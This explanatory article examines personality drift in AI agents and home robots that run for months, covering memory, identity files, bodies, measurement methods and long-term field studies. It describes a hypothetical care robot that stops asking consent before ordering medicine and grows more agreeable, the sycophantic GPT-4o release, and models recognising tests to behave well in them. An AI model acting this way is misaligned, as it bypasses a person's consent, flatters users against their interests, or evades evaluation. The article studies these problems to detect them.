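# Personality drift in embodied agents that accumulate months of lived experience

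## What can change in an agent that runs for months

Personality drift is a lasting change in an artificial agent's dispositions that nobody decided on. An agent here is an AI system that perceives, decides and acts over many steps. It may exist only in software, or it may be embodied, meaning that it senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. An agent's personality is the whole pattern of dispositions shown in its behavior, and the word implies nothing about inner experience. Drift became a practical question once assistants and robots began keeping records of their users and adapting to them over months. Few studies have directly measured a robot's dispositions over that long a period, and most of the evidence comes from software agents or the people who use them.

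A hypothetical household robot helps an older woman who lives alone. It reminds her to eat and take her tablets, fetches things, orders supplies and keeps her company in the evening. In its first weeks it chatted freely, asked before every order from the pharmacy, and corrected her when she misremembered what her doctor had said. Nine months later it talks less, reorders her medicine without asking, and agrees with her more often. Her daughter, who visits once a month, says the robot has become a different character. We can't tell from this description whether any of the three changes is a loss.

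The robot is imaginary, but its parts exist. *MEMOR-E* (Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a four-legged research robot with a tablet screen that gives medication reminders to people with Alzheimer's disease. According to AP's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), a robot named Robbie rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room several times a day and offers to start their exercises. The Astribot Team connected household robots to OpenClaw, a software assistant that keeps its memory in text files (*A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots*, 2026). When one user mentioned that he usually has sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, the system stored the remark and later used it when the robot handled related tasks.

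### How behaviour changes while the weights stay fixed

Most agents of this kind run on a language model whose weights, the numbers that training sets, stay as they were on the day of release. Their behaviour can change all the same. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, describe the cycle in two lines, given here with θ added for the weights:

aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, Sₜ; θ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Φ(Sₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

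At step t the agent receives an observation o, which for the robot means camera images, speech and the time of day. It also has a stored state S, which is everything it has kept from earlier sessions. From o and S, the policy π gives each possible action a probability, and the agent samples an action a from those probabilities. The rule Φ then updates S with o and a before the next step.

Suppose that in the first month the pill box is down to five tablets. The stored state holds an instruction to ask before ordering, so the robot asks. The woman tells it to order them and says it needn't ask every time about the blood-pressure tablets. The robot writes a note: "prefers not to be asked about orders". In the ninth month the pill box is again down to five tablets. The observation and θ are the same as before, but S now contains the note, so the most probable action is to place the order. *Memento-Skills*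 (2026), a paper on agents that learn through stored skills, also makes the point that changes in memory change the policy while the model stays the same.

The note wrongly recorded a remark about one medicine as a rule about all orders. Xu and colleagues identify this step, from a local preference to a permanent default, as the way ordinary conversation can weaken an agent's habit of asking for confirmation, though their evidence comes from software agents in simulated conversations. The mistake may also persist, because a robot that has stopped asking gives its owner fewer chances to say no, and so makes fewer of the observations that would correct the note.

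### Five places where a change can sit

Besides the weights and stored state, an agent's context can change. This is the text and other input the model uses to produce its next output. Information that outlasts the session is kept in long-term memory, the records that an agent saves and later loads or retrieves, and often in an identity file, a stored text that describes who the agent is and how it should behave. A robot's body can also change, affecting both the model's input and the robot's actions. A failing microphone alters an observation before it reaches the model, and a hot motor alters how the robot carries out an action.

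| Place | What alters it | How fast | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The maker's training; continual learning, meaning further training after deployment | In one step, when new weights arrive | By going back to a saved copy |
| Context | Whatever the agent hears, reads and does in the session | Within minutes | Yes, a fresh session clears it |
| Long-term memory | The agent's own notes, summaries and deletions | Daily, with effects that build up over weeks | Partly; lost detail returns only if raw records survive |
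| Identity file | The maker, the owner or the agent itself | As soon as the agent next loads it | The text can; its effects on memory may remain |
| Body | Heat, wear, battery age, repairs, new parts | Minutes for heat, weeks to years for wear | Heat passes; wear needs repair; an aged battery needs replacing |

Context changes an agent's behavior fastest. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue, even when the tasks did not get harder, and *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes agents that lose a distinctive voice during one long session. But a language model discards session-specific information when the session ends, as *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) explains. So unless the session never closed, a change that has lasted months must have been stored somewhere more durable than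 the context.

Drift most likely comes through changes in the agent's memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways memory deteriorates, all of which could affect the robot. Compression drops a detail when the agent shortens its notes, so that "the blood-pressure tablets" disappears from the woman's remark. Interference occurs when thirty approved orders crowd out the one she refused, even though the record of it is still stored. Revision fails when her doctor changes a dose and the robot keeps using the old one. Maintenance causes damage when someone replaces the model that manages the notes. The researchers tested software agents over 50 to 200 simulated sessions and measured whether they still answered correctly. How far such losses alter an agent's dispositions has to be inferred from those results.

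Rewriting summaries makes matters worse, because each new summary works from the last one and small errors compound, as *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found for software agents. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) points the same way in a setting closer to a household. It compared written summaries, revised each night, with a plain history of where the robot had seen each object. The summaries contained less information, and a model that could read the history searched no better when it also wrote summaries. The study covered finding objects, not treating people well, but a raw history also lets someone check what the woman actually said about her tablets.

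An identity file is the easiest of the five to inspect. *MicroVerse* (2026) keeps a fixed original profile beside an editable current one, so a reader can compare them line by line. But restoring the text does not necessarily restore the behaviour. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced a file containing instructions to answer carefully with one containing instructions to answer quickly and decisively, and let the agent collect memories from users who rewarded speed. A second model scored how decisive the agent's style was. The score was 2.0 under the original file and 7.0 after the edit and the memories. With the original file restored and the memories kept, it was still 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

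That experiment used five tasks and one family of models. A follow-up with two families again found large residues, but its memories were unrelated technical questions and answers, and no condition both restored the file and emptied the memory. Tallam concedes that any extra text in the context might have had the same effect. The result is a good reason to check the memory after repairing the file, but it doesn't yet establish how much remains.

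Retraining an agent's weights changes it more deeply than editing its self-description, because retraining alters what Tallam calls "the interpreter of the instruction" rather than the instruction itself. Tallam scores each part of an agent that can change by multiplying how often it changes, how strongly it affects behaviour and how hard it is to reverse, then dividing by how visible it is. The identity file scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The inputs are illustrative guesses, but they explain why the file that changes most readily need not be the main worry. A robot may also have several sets of weights. The Astribot Team uses the robots' own attempts and human corrections to retrain the models that move the arms, but the assistant that talks to the user still calls on those models in the same way. Such a robot could get better at packing a bag without any change in its conversation.

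The evidence on bodies comes from robots and concerns success at tasks. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) simulated overheated joints without changing the robot's control model. The robot completed a lifting task in every trial with cool motors, but in only half with hot ones. They also cite a two-armed robot whose success rate dropped sharply weeks after training, which developers blamed on wear in a few joints. According to *Machines that know they are aging* (2026), batteries lose capacity irreversibly with each charge, but the software usually plans as though they were new. Wear is not inevitable over months, however. *AutoEval* (2025) obtained nearly the same results from its test robots two months and roughly 200 operating hours apart, with limits on joint force and regular pauses for the motors to cool.

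### Drift and its look-alikes

When the daughter says the robot has become a different character, she may be describing drift, an update by the maker, a fault, or a change in her own judgement. Drift comes from the agent's own operation. The note about orders is an example, since neither the woman nor the maker chose the rule it came to contain.

An update changes an agent from outside. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that was markedly more sycophantic, telling users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to several training adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The episode resembles drift in that nobody at the company wanted the flattery. But the change came with a release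 that went out over two days, and a rollback that took about 24 hours removed it. It could occur without any user history, although stored memories made it worse in some cases.

Faults can look much like a change of character. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* addresses complaints in spring 2026 that the company's coding assistant had got worse. One cause was a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the assistant seem forgetful and repetitive. Two other causes were deliberate changes, a lower default for how long the model thinks and an instruction to keep answers short. Each of the three reached different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad decline. All three were in the product around the model, and developers who used the model directly were unaffected.

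In a robot, the remedy depends heavily on correctly identifying what has changed. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a loose camera mount needs repair and recalibration, and that retraining on every deviation may teach the model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. The weights would then retain the effects of a temporary fault.

The remaining possibility is that the robot behaves as it always did. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1,260,967 votes from a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%, and individual voters' own rates rose by a similar amount. People's preferences between the models showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were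 cast. The most likely reason for the rise is that better models kept appearing and raised people's standards. A woman who knows only one robot may not be affected in this way, and comparing answers on a website is very different from living with a robot for nine months. The study shows that people can come to judge an unchanged system differently, but it doesn't establish whether she did.

Simple checks would often show why the robot in the example seems different. If every robot of that make became more agreeable in the same week, the maker's release notes may explain why. If this one went quiet when its microphone began to miss words, it needs a technician. If the daughter cannot tell unlabeled recordings of the first month from those of the ninth, she has probably changed rather than the robot. Cases with more than one cause will be harder to sort, because an update can set off changes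 in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the model that maintains a memory made the memory lose facts it had kept, while memories built on retrieval from stored records were nearly unaffected.

### Manner, skills and values

It also matters what kind of disposition has changed. Manner is how an agent speaks and moves, including its tone, its pace and the length of its answers. Skills are what it can do reliably. Values determine what it aims at, what it gives weight to and what it will not do, and value drift is drift in these. The same visible change can come from any of the three. The robot may talk less because it has picked up a terser style, because it can no longer follow her speech, or because it now gives her company less weight than finishing its tasks.

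The other two changes are just as ambiguous. Reordering without asking looks like a change of values, since the robot seems to give her consent less weight, but it could have learned to recognise reliably which orders she always approves. More agreement could be sycophancy, or the robot could be making fewer mistakes about her life after nine months and so have less to disagree with her about.

One kind of change can also cause another. An instruction at Anthropic to give shorter answers was meant to change the assistant's manner, but it also lowered its score on one evaluation of its work by 3%. Testers can also mistake one kind of change for another. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers were more concerned about the new tone and style, and their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the sycophancy behind it.

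### What a body adds

A chatbot's maker can learn from millions of conversations, but a home robot's own experience comes from one household. The robot has to learn that household's details, such as where the cups go and when a resident naps, and it sees few counterexamples. It can mistake a habit that one person tolerates for a general rule because nobody else is there to object.

Its mistakes are also harder to undo. The Astribot Team's robots must pass checks of authorisation, confirmation and readiness before they move, and text in memory cannot drive the motors directly. These are sensible protections against a bad note, but the robot in the example can order tablets online without moving, and checks that apply only to movement would not stop the order.

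People readily see character in a robot's body. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, notes that owners name their robot vacuum cleaners, decorate them and even mourn them when they stop working. The article is about a furry companion robot whose personality is meant to develop with the relationship. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that owners come to recognise their robot partly by its familiar voice, posture or way of moving. Losing several of these cues at once can lead to what Ru calls identity discontinuity, where the owner judges that it is no longer the same robot. This theory has not yet had long-term tests. If it is right, a replacement loudspeaker that changes the robot's voice could trouble the woman more than the missing question about her medicine.

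## How a change of personality is measured

To measure drift, a tester gives an agent the same probes on its first day and at intervals afterward, then compares the results. A probe can be a question, a described situation or a staged event. In one probe for the household robot, the woman might misstate what her doctor said, and the tester would note whether the robot corrects her. Most published work has tested language models playing characters in simulated conversations, so its methods apply better to robots than its numerical results do.

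Drift is a lasting change, so two readings are too few to show it. If a score rises one month and falls back the next, the rise was not drift. Several readings also help to date a change. If the score jumped in a single week and then stayed level, an update or one bad note is a more likely cause than the slow build-up of memories.

### The frozen copy

The robot's score can change for reasons that have nothing to do with its nine months in the house. The maker may have updated the model, or the second model that grades the answers may have changed. So the tester also needs a control. On the first day she saves a copy of the robot's memory and identity file, lets that copy learn nothing, and gives it the same probes on the same days. The estimate of drift is the change in the live agent (L) minus the change in the frozen copy (F):

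drift = (L₉ − L₀) − (F₉ − F₀)

The subscripts are months. Suppose the live robot agrees with the woman on 62% of probes at first and 70% later, while the frozen copy goes from 62% to 67%. Then what the robot has stored can account for only three of the eight percentage points. The other five came from something the two copies share.

The control reveals only the effects of changes to the parts the tester froze. If both copies call the maker's current model, the comparison isolates changes in the memory and the identity file. To measure the effect of model updates as well, the tester needs an archived copy of the original weights, which users of hosted models rarely have. A robot's body can't be copied, but the tester can temporarily load the frozen memory into the same robot, so that both versions have the same worn joints and failing microphone.

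Probing can also change an agent that remembers. After forty questions about pharmacy orders, the robot may treat the next real order differently. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a system for simulating conversations between language models, avoids this by asking the probe questions in a separate call. The model receives the same instructions and the conversation so far, but its answers are left out of the conversation. The equivalent for a robot is to copy its memory, probe the copy and then delete it.

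### What the tester can record

| Instrument | In the household example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The robot rates "I ask before acting" from 1 to 5 | Whether it does ask |
| Scenario test | The tester sets up a low pill box, real or described, and notes what the robot does | Conduct that differs outside tests |
| Logged conduct | The share of real orders that the robot placed without asking | Changes in the occasions, or in what the owner wants |
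| Distance between answers | How far the text of an answer has moved since the first day | Whether the action changed along with the words |

Questionnaires are the easiest of these methods to use and the most likely to mislead. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared simulated characters' self-ratings with observers' ratings of them during the same conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings moved by at most 0.20 points. Observer ratings of the characters with the most pronounced traits fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the researchers had written the character, and a tester using only the questionnaire would have missed this decline.

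In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose measuring artificial agents with the methods of psychological testing, but without its questionnaires. They give behaviour more weight than self-report and treat an agent's description of itself as one more output to check. They warn that a capable model may learn to recognise familiar tests and behave well in them. To counter this, they propose keeping the right answer fixed and varying everything around it, such as the wording, the order of the evidence, and how upset or confident the user seems.

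Logged conduct avoids the problem of artificial tests, but researchers must divide the number of actions by the number of opportunities for them. If the robot placed two unapproved orders in the first month and six in the ninth, it could be asking less often, or the woman could now be taking three times as many medicines. Scenario tests keep the situation the same, but staging them is slow. At five minutes each, 1,000 trials would take 83 hours, so a tester will have to give most scenarios to the robot's software as text and stage only a few in the kitchen. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also look for traits in its internal activity.

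### The distance between two answers

Luo and Laban measure drift by comparing texts. They turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compute

Driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ)) = 1 − E(A₀)·E(Aₜ) / (‖E(A₀)‖ ‖E(Aₜ)‖)

A₀ is the answer before the conversation begins, Aₜ is the answer to the same question at turn t, and E is the embedding. The score depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. It is 0 when the directions are the same and 2 when they are opposite. The three questions ask which values guide the character's decisions, how it copes with stress and what motivates it.

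Researchers used the drift metric to compare two ways of showing a model its conversation history. The new way labels the model's own remarks as its own and the rest as its partner's. This lowered average drift by between 0.006 and 0.042, depending on the model and the question. These figures mean little until we know how much two answers from an unchanged agent differ, so a tester should measure that first.

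The metric assumes that rewording an answer barely changes its embedding, as Luo and Laban openly state. Even if this holds, the metric can fail to separate wording from conduct. "I always ask before I order" and "I never ask before I order" describe opposite policies in almost the same words, so their embeddings may well be close. A robot whose answers have become terse can also score as having drifted, even though it acts exactly as before.

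*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (Lan, 2026) shows that agents' replies can differ much more than their decisions. Lan gave software agents a personality by two methods and compared 64 matched pairs of decisions. Final replies were 68% shorter under one method, so a measure sensitive to length or style would have scored the agents as different, but they chose the same basic action in 62 of the pairs.

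Another weakness is that the three questions ask the character to describe itself. The metric would be more useful if applied to what the robot says while dealing with an empty pill box, with a separate record of whether it placed the order.

### Noise in the scores

An agent's personality scores can change even when the agent has not changed. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave language models two standard human questionnaires, with statements rated from 1 to 5. They shuffled the statements into 250 orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each statement. In most of the tests they also turned off the random sampling of answers, so that the remaining variation came from the questions and what preceded them. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a single question had a standard deviation above 0.3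 points.

If a tester uses one order in the first month and another in the ninth, and the two readings are independent, their difference on a single item has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points, so an apparent shift of half a point could easily come from the change of order alone. Keeping the order fixed removes this noise but makes the result depend on one arbitrary order, so it is safer to average over many orders at each date.

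Question order matters because earlier questions and answers stay in the context. When Tosato and colleagues asked each question alone, shuffling made no difference. With paraphrased questions, keeping the history made answers less consistent in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and more consistent in the four larger ones. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found in *CAPE* that history improved consistency across seven models. Neither result shows what months of stored history would do. Because a household robot's history keeps growing, the spread of its personality scores may change over time even if the average does not.

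Two obvious ways to make the answers more consistent failed. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model left the answers just as variable, and letting models reason before answering made them more variable. The models tested are now at least a year old, so the checks are worth repeating on current agents.

Good repeatability can also mislead, because getting the same answer each time an agent is restarted shows that its starting point is stable but gives little evidence of how it will change with experience. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), language models playing patients filled in a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 scores were identical. Yet during a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, scores rose in four of five models.

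A change in how an agent answers can also be mistaken for a change in what it thinks. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) simulated societies of agents that argued about politics, and included a neutral topic in each. Results on that topic showed that one measure had failed to replicate across model families because of response style, not real disagreement between the models. The household tester can add a similar check by mixing in true remarks and remarks about trivial matters. If the robot agrees more with all of them, it may have picked up a habit of saying yes. If it agrees more only with false remarks about her medicine, the change is more specific.

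### How many probes are enough

Take the rise in agreement from 62% to 70% and leave the frozen copy aside for a moment. With n independent probes on each occasion, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates. For 100 probes this comes to 0.067, so the rise of 0.08 is about 1.2 standard errors. An unchanged agent would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about 23% of such comparisons. For 1,000 probes the standard error is 0.021 and the same rise is about 3.8 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

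Testing the frozen copy again adds its noise to the calculation. If its agreement rose from 62% to 67%, the remaining three points of the agent's change would have a standard error of three points, even with 1,000 probes for each copy on each occasion. The tester would know that something had changed, but not whether it was drift.

The word "independent" also carries a lot of weight here. Suppose the 1,000 probes are really 50 situations, each in 20 paraphrases. If answers to paraphrases of one situation have a correlation ρ, and there are m paraphrases of each, the effective number of probes is

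n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 probes give about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the rise is again roughly 1.2 standard errors. Repeating the same question adds even less when the answers never vary. We learn no more about other situations from fifty identical scores from a simulated patient than from one.

Using the same probes on both occasions breaks independence in another way, but this can help if the tester compares the answers probe by probe. If 8 of 100 answers switched to agreement and none switched away from it, chance would produce a result that one-sided only about once in 128 tries. If 20 switched to agreement and 12 switched away, the total has also risen by eight points, but the rise is only 1.4 standard errors.

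A fixed set of probes eventually leaks into memory or training data, and a new set may be easier or harder. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, which estimates the properties of each question separately from those of the person answering. Applied to agreement, the chance that an agent gives way on a probe is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

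Here θ is the agent's tendency to give way, b is how hard the probe makes it to give way, and a is how sharply the probe separates agents with different tendencies. An agent with θ = 0.5 gives way 62% of the time on probes with a = 1 and b = 0. If the second set of probes has b = −0.35, the same agent gives way 70% of the time. A slightly easier set of probes would produce the whole apparent change.

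Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also ask whether a test still measures the same thing when conditions change, which with a robot it often won't. If the microphone has got worse, a spoken probe that measured honesty in the first month may measure hearing in the ninth. They want every published profile to state the agent's version, memory settings, tools, test date and margins of error. Without those details, nobody could repeat the household test. Their paper offers a plan and does not report results.

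### Averages and rank order

Psychologists who follow people over years distinguish mean-level change, which is a shift in a group's average, from rank-order stability, which is the extent to which individuals keep their places relative to one another. They usually express rank-order stability as a correlation between the first and last scores. If every robot of one make became eight points more agreeable, the mean would rise but the order would stay the same. If half became more agreeable and half less, the order might change completely without moving the mean.

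People's average trait levels can change within weeks. *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* reports that an eight-week programme produced lasting increases in both traits among younger and older adults. The researchers worried that participants might report the intended changes because they were expected, so they supplemented the questionnaire with weekly reports of behaviour and an indirect test of how participants saw themselves. Extraversion rose on all three measures. Emotional stability rose on the questionnaire and in the weekly reports, but not consistently on the indirect test. Different measures of personality can disagree in people, as they do in agents.

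*Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested whether characters simulated by language models kept the same ranking relative to one another on personal values after conversations on different topics. Every model was less stable than people, even though the comparison favoured the models, but those models are now several generations old. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also found that models' scores varied more than people's across repeated tests. Both studies tested only software, and neither gives a figure that a robot maker could use as a standard today.

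A maker with thousands of robots in homes could track their rank order. The daughter has only one robot, so she can't rank it against others, but she can ask whether its own priorities have stayed in the same order, for example whether it still puts her mother's consent ahead of finishing a task. Psychologists call this ipsative stability, and *Stick to your Role!* also measured it.

### How repeated situations alter a trait

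A theory of how traits change helps the tester decide what to record between probes. The best-developed one here is TESSERA, by the psychologists Wrzus and Roberts. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social–Emotional Trait Development in Adulthood* lists the steps in the acronym: a triggering situation, an expectancy, a state or its expression, and a reaction. A state is how someone behaves, thinks or feels at a given moment, whereas a trait lasts. For example, a party leads a reserved man to expect that he should be sociable. He talks more than usual, and people respond warmly. After many such evenings he may become more outgoing.

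The sequence changes a trait only under certain conditions. One condition, according to *The Enriching Interplay between Openness and Interest*, is that the momentary behaviour differs from the person's usual level. Staying quiet at a party, for example, would not change a man who is quiet at every party. Some field studies fit this account, having linked repeated social behaviour to rises in extraversion and repeated empathic behaviour to rises in agreeableness.

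The steps fit the robot fairly well. The low pill box is the situation, the stored note supplies the expectancy, ordering without asking is the behaviour, and the woman's thanks are the reaction. A tester who logged all four could see which experiences came before a change. People change gradually, but the robot may change much faster, because it can write a note after one remark and act on it the next morning.

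Lan drew on TESSERA for a simulation in which a separate program stored each agent's traits as numbers and a language model wrote its replies. The agents started with agreeableness and conscientiousness each set to 0.80 or 0.20, in all four combinations. Each agent went through 12 events over 36 simulated days, in a setting of cooperation, betrayal or brief upsets.

Comparison conditions froze different parts of the agent. Under cooperation, ratings of how considerate the agents were, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.46 when everything could update, by 0.29 when only the traits were frozen, and by 0.04 when traits, memory and expectations were all frozen. This suggests that most of the change came through memory. Updating the traits seemed to matter more for planning, where it added 0.33 points. But a difference of that size is weak evidence of an effect, because each figure averages only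 four runs, and considerateness also fell by 0.33 under brief upsets in agents whose traits and expectations were both frozen.

The traits changed as the theory predicted. With full updating, cooperation raised agreeableness and conscientiousness by 0.10 on average. Betrayal lowered agreeableness by 0.10 and raised conscientiousness by the same amount, and brief upsets changed neither. Across the 12 runs, the correlation between starting and final values was 0.9613 for agreeableness and 0.9862 for conscientiousness. The average change in agreeableness was zero because the gains and losses cancelled out. A tester who looked only at the mean and the correlation would have concluded that almost nothing had happened, although 8 of the 12 agents had changed, so reports need to include individual scores alongside these two measures.

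The high correlations followed largely from the design. Lan's rules let a trait move by at most 0.03 in each of four periods, or 0.12 in all, while the high and low groups started 0.60 apart. No agent that started low could overtake one that started high, and with those starting values the correlation could not have fallen below about 0.92 whatever the agents went through. The simulation shows what its update rules permit rather than how deployed agents behave. A household robot that can rewrite its own notes has no limit on how far its traits can move unless somebody builds one in.

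## Field studies of robots that lived with people

Since before 2010, researchers have placed robots in people's homes for months at a time, mostly to find out whether people keep using them. Most of these robots ran software that hardly changed during the study. The researchers recorded how often owners used the robot, how they rated it and how they talked about it. None of these studies reports testing the robot's dispositions at the start and again months later. They are relevant to personality drift because they show how much an owner's opinion of a robot can change while the robot stays much the same.

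### A rabbit and a vacuum cleaner

*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reports on the largest of these deployments. The researchers placed 70 robots with users for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' evaluations fell at first and rose later. The researchers link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like something more as it becomes familiar.

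The average can also rise because unhappy owners leave the study. Suppose ten owners always rate their robot 6 out of 7 and ten others always rate it 3. The average is 4.5. If the second group drops out, the average rises to 6, although no robot or owner has changed. A rising average is evidence of growing affection only if the same people supply the ratings each time.

*A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2018), by the same three researchers, reports losses on this scale in a six-month home study of Karotz. Karotz is an internet-connected plastic rabbit, 30 cm high, that reads out news, weather and reminders. The researchers interviewed 21 people before the rabbit arrived, 13 after two months and only 7 after six. By the two-month interviews, the people who had rejected the robot had left the study, and the rest spoke more warmly of its benefits.

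The interviewers also asked whether the robot seemed to have a will or personality. Comments crediting it with a personality made up 3% of the coded experiences after one month, 1% after two and 3% after six. Emotional attachment rose from 2% to 8% between the second and sixth months. These percentages are uncertain because only seven people were left, but there is no sign that attachment depended on seeing the robot's character develop.

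Some of the rabbits behaved differently by the end because their owners had changed the settings, so the change was not drift. People added greetings, scheduled the weather forecast or cut the robot's social talk to a minimum. A 22-year-old student said of hers, "He is completely adjusted to me", and explained that she had constantly searched for better programs.

Owners of robot vacuum cleaners similarly credited the machine with learning. For *Domestic Robot Ecology*, Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010) gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta and made 149 home visits, the last about six months after the robot arrived. The 48 adults rated the robot from 1 to 7 before and after first using it, typically for about 15 minutes. The average rating for intelligent operation rose from 3.6 to 4.04, and the average for emotional attachment rose from 3.92 to 4.42.

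Within two weeks, 13 households had named their Roomba and 19 were talking to it. By the sixth month, only 12 reported talking to it. During the first weeks the robots broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Owners were forgiving because they thought the robot was still learning its surroundings, although this model could not map a house.

The people adapted to their Roombas. They folded rugs, picked up wires, put a book under a lamp so that the robot would not climb it, and cut the tassels off a rug. By the sixth month, many ran the robot in one room at a time. A Roomba should get stuck less often in a home like that, and an owner who forgets the rearranging could easily think the robot had improved with experience.

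### Older adults and a retired reading robot

*Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2022) combined usage logs, which avoid some of the problems of interviews, with older adults' own accounts of having a social robot at home for one to twelve months. Guilt, the robot's movement, how it started interactions, its persona, and whether it met expectations all influenced whether people used it.

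The number of conversations can also fall because the owner has stopped answering, so a log has to record who began each one. The researchers spoke with each participant one month into the hosting period, so the participants' accounts could explain early changes in use but not a change in the ninth month.

*Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared what 28 people aged 70 to 94 wanted from a robot at the beginning and end of a year-long design project. By the end, participants understood the robot better and were more certain how they wanted it to behave. They accepted reminders and scheduling more readily than monitoring or sharing sensitive information.

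Even the evidence for this change in people needs some caution. The first interview used spoken questions, which participants found tedious, so the last one had them sort cards. Only 75% took part in the last interview, some by video because the pandemic had begun. But the finding is plausible. Someone who learns over a year what she wants will give her robot different instructions, and if the robot adapts, its behaviour will change too.

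Home deployments can measure what a robot does. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to hang out near people* tested how well a robot kept company with members of a household, and found that its method did better than a baseline. The study compared two designs, not one robot's behaviour in its first and last months. A dated record of the same behaviour would also show whether a single robot had begun to stay farther away from people.

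The longest follow-up concerns Luka, a tabletop robot about 24 cm tall that recognises picture books and reads them aloud from a preloaded library. Twenty families with children aged three to six used it for about six months in 2021. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 of those families four years later, when the children were seven to ten and had outgrown the books. Eighteen of the 19 families had kept the robot.

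The families recalled that use fell sharply after the first year and then settled at a low level. Affection for the robot lasted better, with twelve families describing it as part of their emotional life and eight children calling it a friend or family member. When the battery ran flat, one nine-year-old cried that the family had killed it. The researchers describe the robot's role as shifting from teaching device to symbolic member of the household. Some families used it to play music or kept it as a souvenir of early childhood.

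On bad days, one mother comforted her child by typing words for Luka to speak, using a feature for parents. A test that scored the robot's behavior from recordings alone might count her kind remarks as a change in Luka's manner. For robots with an app or a remote operator, researchers need a record of which words and movements a person supplied.

### Why novelty confuses the evidence

A new robot attracts interest that fades as people get used to it, which researchers call the novelty effect. Most of the people living with Karotz said the novelty had begun to wear off after a month, and de Graaf and colleagues found it completely gone after two. People who compare their robot's first week with its ninth month are therefore comparing periods when their own interest in it was very different.

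*Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, which discusses isolated students who lived with a robot pet, describes novelty as belonging to the encounter between a person and a device. The same machine can therefore be new to one person and stale to another. In the household example, the daughter has met the robot about nine times, while her mother has lived with it for nine months. They could disagree about its character even if both remember it accurately.

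According to *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts*, the effect varies with people's earlier experience of robots, and researchers usually treat it as noise to reduce. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* points out that unfamiliar technology can also provoke resistance, so early ratings may be too low. A robot could then seem to become friendlier just because its owner had stopped being wary of it.

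Tailoring a robot's conversation to its users has not always kept them interested. Sung and colleagues describe a nine-week classroom trial in which a robot called Robovie held conversations suited to individual children. The children played with it less and less, although by the eighth week they regarded it as part of the class and were making an information board about it. Zhao and McEwen cite a study in which children of eight and nine saw the most human qualities in a robot at their first meeting and generally fewer later, though some children's impressions held up. The others may have come to see the robot as less of a person without any change in the robot itself.

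A change in the average rating of a group of robots has at least three parts:

ΔR = ΔC + ΔN + ΔP

The average rating depends on the robots' conduct, the owners' growing familiarity with them, and who is still answering the questions. With a Roomba that cannot learn, conduct should change little, so most of the movement in ratings must come from the other two. The older studies therefore give a rough idea of how much ratings move without any personality drift. They cannot provide an exact correction for a robot that talks, because people's interest in it may fade at a different speed.

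A tester could estimate the terms by having both newcomers and long-time owners rate the robot as it is now and the frozen copy from its first day. Suppose people who have never met the robot rate the frozen copy 5.3 and the nine-month-old version 5.2, while people who have lived with one for nine months rate them 4.1 and 4.0. Ratings have fallen by 1.3 points between the first meeting and the ninth month, but only 0.1 of that comes from changes in the robot. The comparison works best in situations that don't involve private history, since a newcomer would be puzzled if the robot asked about someone else's hip.

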